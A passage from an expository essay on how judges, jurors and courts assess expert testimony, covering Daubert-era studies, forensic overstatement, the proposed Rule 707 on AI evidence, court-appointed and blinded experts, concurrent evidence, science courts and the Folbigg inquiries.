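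Judges with more training in forensic science reported excluding more forensic evidence. Training may have made them stricter, or strict judges may have sought more training. Excluding more evidence is an improvement only if the additional evidence excluded is bad. About 30% of the judges had received more than a week of training. Everyone in the survey had attended courses at the college, so a typical judge may well have had less training than those surveyed.

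### Fictional cases with planted flaws

In an experiment published in 2000, Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff tested whether judges can tell sound research from flawed research. They gave 144 Florida judges a sexual harassment case much like the one they later used with mock jurors. Some judges read about a sound study, while others read about one that lacked a control group, had a confound or allowed experimenter bias. They also varied whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the study. Neither the flaws nor publication significantly changed the judges' decisions on whether to admit the expert testimony.

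In 2019, Chorn and Kovera varied how consistently a psychological test gave the same person the same score, and how well it measured what it was supposed to measure. Neither difference influenced the decisions of judges, lawyers or mock jurors. Legal training and experience as a judge apparently did not help people notice that a test was poor.

A judge can be strict without being good at telling reliable experts from unreliable ones, like Ben, the novice who rejected most claims whether or not they were correct. How often judges exclude experts therefore does not measure how well they choose.

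These experiments probably made the task harder than it is in court, because the judges read short summaries and nobody pointed out the flaws. In a real dispute, the opposing lawyer files a brief and may bring an expert to a hearing. But the lawyers in Kovera's earlier study criticized the design of a sound study as often as they criticized the design of a flawed one. A judge would learn from such criticism that one side objects to the study, but not whether the objection is valid.

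### Whether *Daubert* made judges stricter

The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal trial judges in 1991 and again in 1998, five years after *Daubert*. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002) reports results from more than 300 judges in each survey. Each judge described their most recent civil trial in which an expert testified. The share who had limited or excluded some expert testimony rose from 25% to 41%. The share who ever held pretrial hearings on whether to admit experts rose from 51% to 77%.

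The increase may understate how much stricter judges became. The surveys covered only trials in which at least one expert testified, so they missed cases that ended because the judge had excluded every expert on one side. Yet judges who limited or excluded testimony seldom gave the reasons that *Daubert* is best known for. The table shows the reasons they gave in the 1998 survey, in which a judge could give several.

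| Reason for limiting or excluding testimony | Share of trials in which judges did so |
|---|---|
| It was not relevant | 47% |
| The witness was not qualified | 42% |
| It would not help the jury or judge decide | 40% |
| The facts or data were unreliable | 22% |
| The principles and methods were unreliable | 18% |
| The method lacked general acceptance, peer review or enough testing | Under 8% |
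| The theory was not falsifiable, or the error rate was unknown or too high | Under 2% |

Judges may have avoided falsifiability and error rates because they did not understand them, as Gatowski and colleagues' results suggest. But these criteria may also have been of little use for much of the testimony, because most of the experts were not research scientists. About 43% worked in medicine or mental health, and 12% were economists, who usually estimated lost wages or similar harm. Only 8% came from scientific specialties such as chemistry, and fewer than 1% were toxicologists. If an economist assumes that an injured waiter would have become a surgeon, a judge can sensibly object that the facts do not support the assumption, and asking whether it is falsifiable adds little.

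Jurs describes a 2001 study in which Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill counted rulings in published opinions from federal civil cases. In the four years before *Daubert*, reliability was an issue in 68% to 71% of the disputes they examined, compared with 76% to 89% in the four years after. Judges also became more likely to find experts unreliable. Published opinions greatly exaggerate how common such disputes are, because judges usually write opinions about questions that the parties contest. Two thirds of the judges in Jurs's own survey said that lawyers challenged reliability in no more than 5% of cases with experts.

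Exclusion rates are hard to interpret because lawyers respond to a stricter standard by changing which experts they offer. Suppose lawyers offer 100 experts, 30 of whom use bad methods, and judges exclude 10 of the 30. After the standard tightens, lawyers stop offering 25 of the bad experts, and judges exclude the remaining five. The exclusion rate falls from 10% to about 7%, even though the number of bad experts who testify falls from 20 to none.

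In 2005, Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon avoided this problem by studying how often defendants moved cases from state to federal court, which they can often do if the parties come from different states. Federal courts apply *Daubert*, so if it is stricter than *Frye*, defendants in *Frye* states have an extra reason to move. They lose that reason when their state adopts *Daubert*, so fewer of them should then move. Cheng and Yoon found no significant difference, and concluded that a state's choice of standard mattered little in practice.

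Jurs and Scott DeVito reached the opposite conclusion from a database of millions of cases, finding that civil litigants behaved as if *Daubert* were stricter. In Jurs's survey, 87% of judges in *Daubert* states also thought it was the stricter test, while judges in *Frye* states were evenly split. *Daubert* probably encouraged judges to scrutinize experts more closely, at least in federal civil cases. But defendants choose the court they expect to favor them, so their choices don't show which court is more accurate.

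### The reasons judges give

Judges may consider errors more often than they use *Daubert*'s terms for them. In *The Hidden Daubert Factor*, Meixner and Seidman Diamond (2014) analyzed judicial opinions and found that judges often examined how an expert's method could go wrong without mentioning an error rate. This "implicit error rate analysis" predicted whether the judge admitted the evidence. Meixner and Seidman Diamond conclude that judges make substantial efforts to assess methods directly instead of relying only on peer review and general acceptance. The persuasion theory behind many mock-jury experiments calls this kind of direct assessment the central route.

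This partly offsets the survey findings, because a judge who cannot define an error rate may still ask sensible questions about mistakes. It does less to offset the experimental findings, because a judge can discuss a study's methods at length and still criticize a sound study or miss a confound. Judges also write opinions to justify their rulings, so the reasons they give may not be the ones that persuaded them.

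An expert's field may serve as another cue. In a random sample of 575 federal rulings from 2015 to 2018, judges admitted all the contested testimony from 67% of natural scientists, 62% of medical experts and 46% of social scientists. The gaps remained after adjusting for other differences, such as whether the expert had a doctorate. Judges may share the public's view that physics and biology are more scientific than sociology. But they excluded natural scientists altogether about as often as experts overall (24% against 23%). The difference was that they seldom admitted only part of a natural scientist's testimony. The rulings also contain no independent measure of quality, so the contested testimony from social scientists may have been weaker.

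### Evidence that nobody challenges

Judges rarely examine an expert's methods unless a lawyer asks them to. In Krafka and colleagues' 1998 survey, the parties did not dispute admissibility in nearly half of the trials, and judges very rarely raised it themselves. Gatekeeping therefore depends on lawyers noticing bad science and having the money and time to fight it.

In a 2019 study, Tess Neal and colleagues examined 364 psychological tests that experts use in legal cases. Only about 40% of the tests had generally favorable technical reviews. Yet in a sample of several hundred court cases involving such tests, lawyers challenged a test in only about 5%. About a third of the challenges succeeded, so judges excluded a test in fewer than 2% of cases. Some of the poorly reviewed tests may have been adequate for their purpose in the case, but it is very unlikely that lawyers challenged most of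 the bad ones.

Challenges also succeed less often for criminal defendants than for companies facing lawsuits. The legal scholar Michael Risinger reported in 2000 that civil defendants won most of their challenges to the reliability of plaintiffs' experts, while criminal defendants won fewer than one in ten of their challenges to the prosecution's experts.

Some of the evidence for this gap is weaker than it looks. A 2002 study by Jennifer Groscup and colleagues found that trial judges had admitted prosecution experts far more often than defense experts, but it relied on appeals, which would show a large gap even if trial judges treated both sides alike. Convicted defendants appeal when a judge has admitted the prosecution's expert or excluded their own. If a judge admits a defense expert and the jury acquits, the prosecution generally cannot appeal, so the ruling never enters the sample.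 The 575 federal rulings from 2015 to 2018 also favored prosecutors over criminal defendants, but only about 30 of them came from criminal cases.

There are still good reasons to think that prosecution experts face less scrutiny. A company defending a lawsuit over PCBs can hire several toxicologists to attack the plaintiff's expert, while a criminal defendant with a public defender may have no expert. Courts have also admitted fingerprints, firearms comparison and similar evidence for decades, so a judge who excludes it has to depart from many earlier rulings.

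### Forensic testimony that judges admitted

In a 2009 study, Brandon Garrett and Peter Neufeld read transcripts from the trials of 137 people whom DNA evidence later exonerated. Forensic analysts had testified for the prosecution in every trial, and in 82 of them, or 60%, analysts made claims that the science did not support. Some invented statistics, and others presented evidence that fit many people as if it pointed to the defendant. Defense lawyers seldom challenged this testimony effectively, and few had experts of their own.

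The FBI found an even higher rate when it reviewed its examiners' testimony about hair comparison. Comparing hairs under a microscope can rule a person out, but it cannot show that a hair came from one person and no one else. Examiners sometimes testified that it could, or gave a probability that no data supported. In 2015 the FBI announced that examiners had made erroneous statements in 257 (96%) of the 268 trials reviewed so far in which they had given evidence against a defendant. These included 33 of the 35 cases in which the defendant received a death sentence.

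Neither figure measures how often forensic testimony in general is wrong. Garrett and Neufeld studied only wrongful convictions, where bad evidence is likely to be more common, and many of the people convicted in the hair cases may be guilty. Much of the testimony also came before *Daubert* or before the relevant state adopted it. But the FBI's review covered testimony from nearly all of its hair examiners over many years, during which judges, defense lawyers and juries repeatedly heard the same overstatement without stopping it. Each court that admitted hair comparison also set a precedent for later courts, and the resulting series of rulings could look like independent agreement although few of the courts had tested the claim.

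Scientific reviews in 2009 and 2016 concluded that several common forensic methods lacked adequate testing. *Up to the Courts* (2018), an article in a journal for judges, reports that courts remained highly reluctant to exclude established methods. Some judges instead limited what examiners could say, for example by letting a firearms examiner describe similarities between two shell casings but not estimate the chance that another gun had produced them. Such limits could affect verdicts, since Schweitzer's mock jurors convicted more often when an examiner sounded certain. Critics say jurors may still give the similarities too much weight if nobody tells them how common such similarities are.

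### Judging whether a field tests itself

The best defense of gatekeeping is that a judge can find out whether a field checks its own work without mastering the field. *Up to the Courts* describes a 2008 hearing at which Judge Jed Rakoff asked a firearms examiner for his error rate. The examiner said it was zero, because "in every case I've testified, the guy's been convicted." Rakoff did not need to know anything about firearms to see the flaw. A conviction does not show that the examiner matched the right gun, especially if the jury convicted because of the match.

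The article contrasts forensic examiners with car mechanics, who can learn from their mistakes because they find out at once whether a repair worked. A bite-mark examiner seldom learns who really left the mark, so decades of experience may make the examiner more confident but no more accurate. A judge can ask how often an expert gets results that could prove the expert's conclusions wrong. If that almost never happens, the judge can ask for tests on samples whose source is known.

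This approach is realistic because the same few questions apply to many fields. A judge can ask whether examiners knew they were being tested, whether the samples were as difficult as those in real cases, who ran the test and how many answers were wrong. Learning to ask these questions takes far less time than learning toxicology, ballistics and genetics. The approach also shifts the judge's attention from an expert's credentials to a track record, which Goldman considered potentially the best cue.

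The answers can still be hard to interpret. Suppose examiners compare 1,000 pairs of bullets fired from different guns. They correctly rule out 490 pairs, wrongly declare 10 matches and call the other 500 inconclusive. False matches make up 1% of all comparisons but 2% of definite answers, and the examiners may have called the hardest pairs inconclusive. A judge who hears only "1%" could underestimate the risk in a case where the examiner gave a definite answer. Kovera and McAuliff's results also suggest that many judges would not notice a badly designed test.

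The approach works best where researchers can create samples with known answers, as they can with bullets but not with cancers like Joiner's. In a case like his, the judge can check whether the expert's studies had control groups and whether other scientists repeated them. But deciding whether those studies support a conclusion about one man requires some expertise the judge lacks.

### The 2023 amendment and the new reference manual

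As Furman notes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), rulemakers amended Rule 702 in December 2023 because many courts had been letting juries decide whether expert testimony met its requirements. Some appeals courts have since demanded closer scrutiny. In *EcoFactor v. Google* (2025), the Federal Circuit ordered a new trial on damages because a patent expert's account of what other companies had agreed to pay did not match their contracts. In *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025), the Ninth Circuit said that judges should not presume that expert testimony is admissible. But in *Rutledge* (2026), the Second Circuit restored three experts whom a trial judge had excluded. We cannot tell from a handful of appeals whether trial judges now exclude more experts, or whether they exclude the right ones.

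The amendment clarifies who must evaluate an expert's methods but does not make the evaluation easier. If judges are no better than jurors at spotting a confound, stricter gatekeeping will move some mistakes from the jury to the judge. It will also change which side the mistakes hurt. A jury that hears a bad expert may still reject the testimony, but if a judge excludes a plaintiff's sound expert before trial, the plaintiff usually loses the case.

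The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* explains fields such as statistics, epidemiology and toxicology to judges who have not studied them. The National Academies and Federal Judicial Center published its fourth edition at the end of 2025, the first new edition since 2011. The manual could help with the basic concepts that Gatowski and colleagues found missing, but a judge could learn what a confound is and still fail to spot one in a study.

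Judges also have to trust whoever writes the guide. Early in 2026, the Federal Judicial Center removed a new chapter on climate science from its version after Republican state attorneys general complained that it was biased. Most judges don't know enough about climate science to settle that complaint themselves. Levy describes this difficulty, in which a novice who needs help choosing between experts must first choose whose help to accept.

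### Proposed Rule 707 and evidence from AI

Rule 702 applies to experts who testify, including those who rely on AI, but it may not apply when a party offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert. In an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin warns that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. Furman gives the example of a witness who ran a facial recognition program but has no idea how it works. Without a new rule, a party might avoid scrutiny of its evidence by not calling an expert who could answer questions about it.

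In August 2025, the federal judiciary asked for public comment on a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The draft would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if a human witness giving the same testimony would have had to meet them. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reprints the draft, which exempted simple scientific instruments.

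Many commenters objected that the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some saw no need for a rule yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that prosecutors were already using such evidence. Commenters also disagreed about whether courts should ever admit AI evidence without an expert to explain it.

The advisory committee revised the draft in May 2026 to cover only artificial intelligence. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its answer. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to notify the other side in advance.

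The committee's explanatory note takes much the same approach as the defense of gatekeeping. Under the note, a judge should usually exclude a system's answer if nobody can explain how the system reached it. But the party offering the answer can still get it admitted by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and show, for example through validation studies, that it seldom makes mistakes. Judges should also consider whether those tests resembled the case at hand and whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system. A judge might therefore admit a facial recognition match without understanding the program, but not if the only tests used clear, well-lit photographs and the match came from a blurred video.

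Jurors would then have to weigh an answer from a program that no lawyer can cross-examine, though the other side could challenge it with reports or its own expert. The committee suggests that judges tell jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Mock-jury experiments give little reason to expect such an instruction to have much effect.

The rule is unlikely to take effect soon. The committee decided in May not to seek comment on the revised draft until technology experts had examined it. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the judiciary's Standing Committee sent it back for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated any version was more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching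 toward mothballing" the project. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, the advisory committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed.

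## Court-appointed experts, concurrent evidence and science courts in practice

Gatekeeping leaves each side free to choose its own experts, and many reformers see that freedom as the underlying problem. They have proposed letting the court choose the experts, hiding from experts which side is paying them, or having opposing experts testify together. None of these procedures has been properly tested for accuracy. Evaluations of joint testimony mostly measured users' satisfaction, while experiments on court-appointed and "blinded" experts measured whether mock jurors believed them. The closest thing to an accuracy check is that later scientific reviews reached the same conclusions as a US panel on breast implants. A more ambitious proposal, for a "science court" that would rule on disputed facts, was never fully tested.

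### Rule 706

*Scientists as Experts Serving the Court* (Rubinfeld and Cecil, 2018) describes three ways for an American court to bring in its own scientist. The scientist can testify as a witness, advise the judge on science much as a law clerk advises on law, or act as a special master, who resolves part of the case and writes a report.

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, a judge can appoint an expert witness at a party's request or on the judge's own initiative. The expert tells both sides what he or she has found, and either side may question the expert under oath before the trial and cross-examine the expert during it. In most civil cases, the parties pay the expert in proportions the judge sets. The judge also decides whether the jury is told that the court appointed the expert. Each side can still call its own experts.

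Judges rarely use this power. In *Court-Appointed Experts*, Cecil and Willging (1993) report a survey of all 537 active federal trial judges. Of the 431 who replied, only 86 had ever appointed an expert under the rule, and just over half of those had done so only once. But 87% of the judges who gave an opinion thought such experts could help in at least some cases. Sidak (2013), who had served as a court's economist himself, still described the practice as "rarely employed" in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*.

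When Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare, 50 said that appointing an expert was an extraordinary measure and 39 mentioned respect for the adversarial system. One practical obstacle was that judges often did not realize they needed help until just before the trial. Another was that parties dislike paying for a witness who may damage their case, and some cannot afford to. Finding an expert was easier, mainly because judges asked people they knew, but this makes the choice depend on a judge's acquaintances.

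In one case the judges described, opponents of a planned school for children with disabilities said the site lay on a seismic fault. Outstanding experts on both sides contradicted each other, and the judge felt that they "had become advocates". He could have ruled that the opponents had not proved their claim, but the defendants had refused to allow the tests that might have proved it. The court's expert recommended specific tests, the judge ordered them, and they ruled out the danger. The expert was useful because he found a way to get new evidence, which is better than a third opinion on the old evidence.

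### The breast implant panel

The most ambitious use of Rule 706 came in lawsuits by women who said silicone gel breast implants had given them diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. By October 1999, more than 27,000 federal cases had gone to Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama for pretrial proceedings. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) examines his experiment with a national panel of scientists and compares it with a smaller panel in Oregon.

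The plaintiffs' lawyers asked for the national panel. They feared that judges around the country would appoint local experts and then exclude the plaintiffs' evidence. One lawyer called the panel "our last chance to keep the right to jury trials alive". The manufacturers objected, mainly because they thought a judge handling pretrial matters had no power to prepare testimony for trials elsewhere.

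In May 1996, Pointer appointed a six-member selection panel, which spent about half its time checking candidates for conflicts of interest. It nominated an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist, and all four had joined the science panel by September. Pointer asked them whether published research gave a scientific basis for concluding that the implants caused disease, and whether reasonable scientists might disagree with their answer. The second question is a sensible precaution when the court chooses the experts.

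The parties gave the panel more than 35 feet of documents. In November 1998 the four scientists delivered a report, each having written one chapter. The epidemiologist found no association between implants and any of the connective tissue diseases. The toxicologist concluded that most of the animal data showed no effect on the frequency or severity of autoimmune disease. The immunologist and the rheumatologist criticized many of the studies and found no distinctive illness in women with implants. In April 1999, lawyers questioned the scientists on video for eight days so that courts could play the testimony at later trials.

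The Oregon panel was much quicker and cheaper, partly because its members only had to report to one judge and answer the parties' questions at a hearing, instead of recording testimony for trials across the country.

| | National panel | Oregon panel |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 27,000 | About 70 |
| Task | Testify on whether implants cause disease | Advise the judge on which experts to admit |
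| Duration | 3 years | 4 months |
| Cost of the experts | About $940,000 | About $76,000, including the person who helped find them |
| Cost of lawyers to represent the experts | Over $1.1 million | None |

In Oregon, Judge Robert Jones found his four advisors with help from a medical professor who was also his first cousin. Three of the four found little scientific support for the plaintiffs' experts. The fourth, an epidemiologist, thought the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had generally reasoned as others in their field do. Jones excluded their testimony anyway, on other grounds, and so overruled an advisor in that advisor's own field rather than simply deferring.

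The national panel mostly affected the litigation through settlements. Cases settled at about the same rate as before, but Pointer thought the report had lowered the amounts, because claims of disease throughout the body had lost their value. Judges also cited the report when they excluded experts who blamed implants for such diseases. In one case a judge kept the panel's findings from the jury, which awarded the plaintiff $10 million. The judge then overturned the award for lack of reliable scientific evidence. Editors were still working on the videos in March 2001, and by then few cases remained where a jury could watch them.

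Hooper and colleagues note that independent scientific reviews later agreed with both panels. This is better evidence of accuracy than any other procedure of this kind has, but the reviews were not fully independent. The reviewers had to rely on much of the same research, and the Institute of Medicine's 1999 review also examined the national panel's report. If the studies had missed a real risk, the panels and the reviewers could have missed it too.

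Using one panel for so many cases also concentrates the risk of error. If separate juries each have a 20% chance of being wrong about causation, some will err while others get it right. If one panel has the same chance of being wrong and everyone follows it, there is a 20% chance that all 27,000 cases come out wrong on that question. The expected number of errors is the same, but the panel's mistake would be far harder to notice because no jury would have reached a different answer.

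Careful screening also did not prevent disputes over the panel's neutrality. While serving on the panel, one scientist asked a manufacturer involved in the lawsuits to help pay for a conference on an unrelated subject. The plaintiffs asked Pointer to remove the scientist and withdraw the report. He refused because he found the scientist's work objective and the instructions about such contacts ambiguous, but he let the plaintiffs' lawyers ask about the funding request at length on video.

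### Whether jurors defer to the court's expert

A common objection to Rule 706 is that jurors will treat the court's expert as infallible. Cecil and Willging's interviews with judges offer some support for this. Of the 58 judges who described how a case ended, only two said the result was inconsistent with the expert's advice. In one series of asbestos trials, jurors agreed with the court's doctor in 13 of 16 cases.

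This agreement does not show blind deference. Judges tend to appoint an expert when the two sides' experts seem evenly matched or when one side has no credible expert, and in either situation one more opinion should often decide the case. Suppose two opposing experts are each right 80% of the time. Their opinions cancel out, leaving even odds. If a third expert is equally reliable and errs independently, the side that expert supports has an 80% chance of being right. Jurors would have good reason to follow the third expert even if they gave the court appointment no special weight.

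In *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991) tested whether court appointment changes how jurors treat an expert. They showed 686 registered voters a video of a rape trial in which either one side had called the expert or the court had appointed one. The testimony was either one-sided or balanced. The mock jurors gave the court's expert no more weight than a party's. But those who deliberated responded less to the content of the testimony when it came from the court's expert. They may have examined it less closely, which would make a neutral expert's mistakes harder to catch.

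In Cooper and Hall (2000), *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert*, mock jurors heard a lawsuit over a car accident, with a medical expert on each side. In some versions, a court-appointed expert also testified and supported either the injured plaintiff or the defendant. Jurors sided with the court's expert in every version except when he favored a corporate defendant.

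The two experiments are compatible because Brekke and colleagues changed who had appointed an expert, while Cooper and Hall added an expert who broke a tie. The corporate exception suggests that jurors' deference has limits, though not necessarily sensible ones, since being a company does not make a defendant more likely to have injured someone. Neither experiment shows whether jurors would reject a court-appointed expert who was wrong. If jurors usually follow these experts, their verdicts will be about as accurate as the experts are. Nobody has measured that accuracy, and a neutral expert may search less thoroughly than two opposed advocates, as Dewatripont and Tirole's model predicts.

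### Experts who don't know who is paying

The legal scholar Christopher Robertson has proposed a way to reduce bias without asking judges to choose experts. In Robertson (2010), *Blind Expertise*, the main idea is that an expert who does not know which side has asked for an opinion cannot slant it to please that side. The procedure, which Robertson, in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution*, sets out in more detail, has five steps:

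1. A party to a lawsuit pays an intermediary for an expert opinion.
2. The intermediary chooses a qualified expert, for example at random from a list.
3. The expert reviews the case without learning which side is paying.
4. If the opinion is unfavorable, the party can keep it secret and either hire an ordinary expert or settle.
5. If the opinion is favorable and the party wants to use it in court, the party has to reveal every other blinded opinion it obtained on the same question.

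The last step stops a party from buying blinded opinions until it gets one it likes. If only one in five qualified doctors would support the plaintiff, a plaintiff who secretly consulted five at random would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding at least one supporter. Without the disclosure rule, a jury would hear from the supporter and never learn about the others.

Lawyers seldom need to search this way now, because they can often predict what an expert will say. In a study Robertson cites, only 21% of doctors who frequently testify about brain injuries at birth came close to dividing their work evenly between plaintiffs and defendants. *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (Robertson and Yokum, 2012) reports that in asbestos cases, radiologists working for plaintiffs found abnormalities 95.9% of the time, while a panel of reviewers found them 4.5% of the time. Defense lawyers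 had retained the reviewers, so the second figure is not a neutral benchmark.

Robertson and Yokum tested how jurors respond to blinding by showing 275 people an online video of a medical malpractice trial. Each side had a medical expert. In some versions one of the two was blinded, and in the others neither was. The researchers designed the case so that the doctor had been negligent, but only 46% of jurors found negligence when neither expert was blinded. Jurors thought blinded experts were more credible. A blinded expert roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that called him and moved damages in that side's favor by over $100,000.

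The experiment therefore had something close to a right answer. Jurors' baseline chance of reaching the correct verdict was 46% (odds of 46 to 54). A blinded expert who correctly saw negligence would double those odds, raising the chance to about 63%, while one who missed it would halve them, lowering the chance to about 30%. If blinded experts were right 80% of the time in cases like this one, about 56% of jurors would reach the correct verdict (0.8 × 63% + 0.2 × 30%). If the experts were right less than about half the time, jurors would do better without them.

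Whether jurors should trust blinded experts more depends on whether blinding makes experts more accurate. There are good reasons to expect it does. Robertson cites research in which the same fingerprint examiner gave different answers about the same prints after hearing different background information. But blinding cannot correct an error that everyone in a field makes. A blinded bite-mark examiner, for example, would have no reason to favor the prosecution but would still be using a method with little scientific support.

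Jurors may also respond differently in criminal cases. *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* (2016) reports that a blinded expert made acquittal more likely when testifying for the defense but did not similarly help the prosecution. In the civil case, juries that deliberated found blinded experts more credible, though the other facts and the jurors' cultural values still mattered a great deal.

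### Concurrent evidence

In concurrent evidence, which lawyers often call "hot-tubbing", the parties still use their own experts, but those experts testify together. Australian courts and tribunals have done the most to develop it. *Conferral of Experts in the State Administrative Tribunal* (Spillane, 2013) describes how a Western Australian tribunal does this. The experts first prepare a joint statement. At the hearing they sit together in the witness box, and the tribunal takes them through the issues one at a time, generally using the joint statement. The experts can respond to and question each other directly. The lawyers can ask questions too, but the tribunal leads the discussion.

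In an ordinary trial, lawyers have to find the weaknesses in an expert's testimony, and Kovera's experiment suggests they do this badly. A joint session could help a novice judge because another expert can object immediately, and the judge can ask for a reply while the point is still fresh. Experts may also be more careful in front of people who would notice an exaggeration. A lawyer in the breast implant litigation told Hooper and colleagues that the parties' experts had made unusual admissions when they spoke before the scientists on the panel.

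The procedure also has risks. A forceful expert may dominate a better-informed one, and two experts who want to seem reasonable may agree on a compromise that the evidence doesn't support. The judge may also be unable to follow their discussion. Exchanges of reasons helped Boudreau and McCubbins's listeners mainly on easy problems, but judges presumably need the most help with difficult evidence.

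The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, a federal body that reviewed Australian government decisions, published an evaluation of concurrent evidence in November 2005. It covered 48 cases that used the procedure, nearly all of them disputes over veterans' benefits or workers' compensation with conflicting medical evidence. Tribunal members were satisfied with the procedure in almost every case. Most said that it improved the evidence, made the experts' views easier to compare and helped them decide. Most lawyers and experts were also broadly satisfied. In most cases, hearings took less time or about the same time, but individual experts tended to spend longer giving evidence, which can raise the parties' costs.

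England and Wales formally adopted the procedure in April 2013, with similar results. The main study is the Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016), which drew on the views of judges, lawyers and experts who had used the procedure. Fosler and Swan, two lawyers, report that every judge and 94% of practitioners thought it helped the court. According to the law firm Stewarts, the Council concluded that the procedure improved the quality of expert testimony, saved court time and helped judges settle disputed issues. But lawyers had shown little interest in using it voluntarily. Elliott, another lawyer, reports in *Hot-tubbing*, a review of the study, that there is little evidence the procedure has cut costs, one of its purposes. Shorter hearings may not be cheaper if experts spend more time preparing or waiting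 to speak.

The Australian legal scholar Gary Edmond objects that none of this shows whether concurrent evidence leads to more accurate decisions. A judge may feel better informed after a clear and friendly discussion and still side with the wrong expert. People who use the procedure can reliably say whether it was quick and easy to follow, but not whether it led them to the right answer. *Assessing concurrent expert evidence*, by Edmond, Ferguson and Ward, later reviewed what is known about the procedure's use in the United Kingdom.

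Edmond's objection seems right, and it applies equally to judges' confidence in traditional cross-examination. Researchers could compare the two formats without much difficulty by choosing medical or engineering questions with known answers, having the same pairs of experts argue about them in both formats, and counting how often judges reach the right conclusion. They would also need to include cases in which the expert who is wrong is the better speaker. Until someone does this, a court can choose concurrent evidence because it is convenient, but has little basis for calling it more accurate. The idea still attracts support, including from the former US federal judge Nancy Gertner, who has proposed joint testimony as one of several modest changes that might make American trials more accurate.

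### Science courts

All these procedures leave the final decision to a judge or jury. In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution in which scientists would decide disputed scientific questions that affect public policy. Its supporters called it a "science court", although it would not have tried legal cases. In 1976 a US presidential advisory task force, which Kantrowitz chaired, published a plan for an experiment to test the idea.

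Under the plan, each side of a controversy would have a "case manager" to present its evidence. The case managers would first list the factual claims they considered important, then accept or challenge each other's claims so that the hearing could focus on the disputed ones. The judges would be capable scientists from neighboring fields with no obvious stake in the result. After hearing the two sides question each other, they would publish their conclusions about the facts and, where the evidence was too weak, could suggest research to settle the matter. They would not recommend policy. A science court on nuclear power, for example, might estimate the chance of a serious accident but would leave elected officials to decide whether that chance was acceptable.

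The proposal had an important advantage over a jury trial, because judges with scientific training could check parts of an argument that a novice has to take on trust. Judges from neighboring fields would understand the methods and be less likely than specialists to have already taken sides, but they might lack the knowledge needed to see a subtle mistake.

Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so neatly. To determine whether a chemical is "safe", a scientist has to decide how much evidence of harm is enough, which depends partly on how bad a mistake in either direction would be. Critics also feared that an official ruling would give uncertain findings too much authority, and that the losing side would not accept it.

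The best-known attempt to hold a science court never reached a hearing. In the late 1970s, Minnesota farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line, and Governor Rudy Perpich suggested a science court to examine its effects on health and safety. Opponents wanted the hearing to cover other questions too, including whether the state needed the line. The two sides never agreed on terms, and the utilities built the line. A science court needs both sides to agree on which factual question matters, but people fighting about a power line may disagree about the question as much as the answer. No one has since fully tested the task force's plan, so there is no evidence on whether its judges would have been accurate.

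### The Folbigg inquiries

A case in Australia came closer to giving scientists a formal role in a legal decision. In 2003, a few months after Sally Clark's successful appeal, a jury in New South Wales convicted Kathleen Folbigg of the murder of three of her babies and the manslaughter of a fourth. The children had died between 1989 and 1999. The prosecution relied on entries in Folbigg's diaries and on how unlikely it seemed that four children in one family would die naturally.

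The state later held two inquiries into the convictions. By the time of the first, geneticists had found that Folbigg and both her daughters carried a rare variant of the CALM2 gene, which helps control the heartbeat. One team thought the variant had probably caused the girls' deaths, while other specialists thought its effects were uncertain. Reginald Blanch, the retired judge who led the inquiry, preferred the more cautious view. In 2019 he concluded there was no reasonable doubt about Folbigg's guilt.

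In 2020 an international team published laboratory experiments suggesting that the variant could cause dangerous heart rhythms. The next year, 90 scientists and doctors signed a petition for Folbigg's pardon. The petition was weaker evidence than 90 independent opinions would have been, because many signatories worked in other fields and had presumably relied on the same few specialists.

The second inquiry began in 2022 under Thomas Bathurst, a former chief justice of the state. The Australian Academy of Science, as independent scientific adviser, recommended experts and helped frame the questions for them. Bathurst found reasonable doubt about all the convictions. Folbigg received a pardon in June 2023, after 20 years in prison, and an appeal court quashed the convictions that December.

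The Academy was well placed to help identify the relevant experts, which judges find difficult. A judge who needs a specialist in one rare heart condition is unlikely to know any, and a party's lawyers will look for one who supports their case. But the inquiry then had to trust the Academy, whose president had signed the petition in 2021. Under the breast implant panel's rules, a public position like that would have counted as a potential source of bias. This does not mean that the Academy's advice was biased, and Bathurst made the final decision himself.

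It is unclear whether the Academy's help led to a better decision, because the second inquiry also had laboratory results that the first did not. Blanch might have decided differently if he had seen them, and Bathurst might have reached the same conclusion without the Academy. Bathurst only had to decide whether there was reasonable doubt. The experiments showed that the variant could plausibly have killed the two girls, but no test can now establish whether it did.

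## Field data on patients and other buyers of expert services

Patients choose between experts far more often than jurors do, and with less help. A licensing board decides who may practice, but patients don't hear surgeons cross-examined as jurors hear expert witnesses. Economists and health researchers have studied how patients and other buyers fare by checking medical records or sending people to pose as customers. Unlike laboratory experiments, these undercover visits let researchers observe how professionals behave at work when they don't know that anyone is checking.

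### Why experience teaches buyers so little

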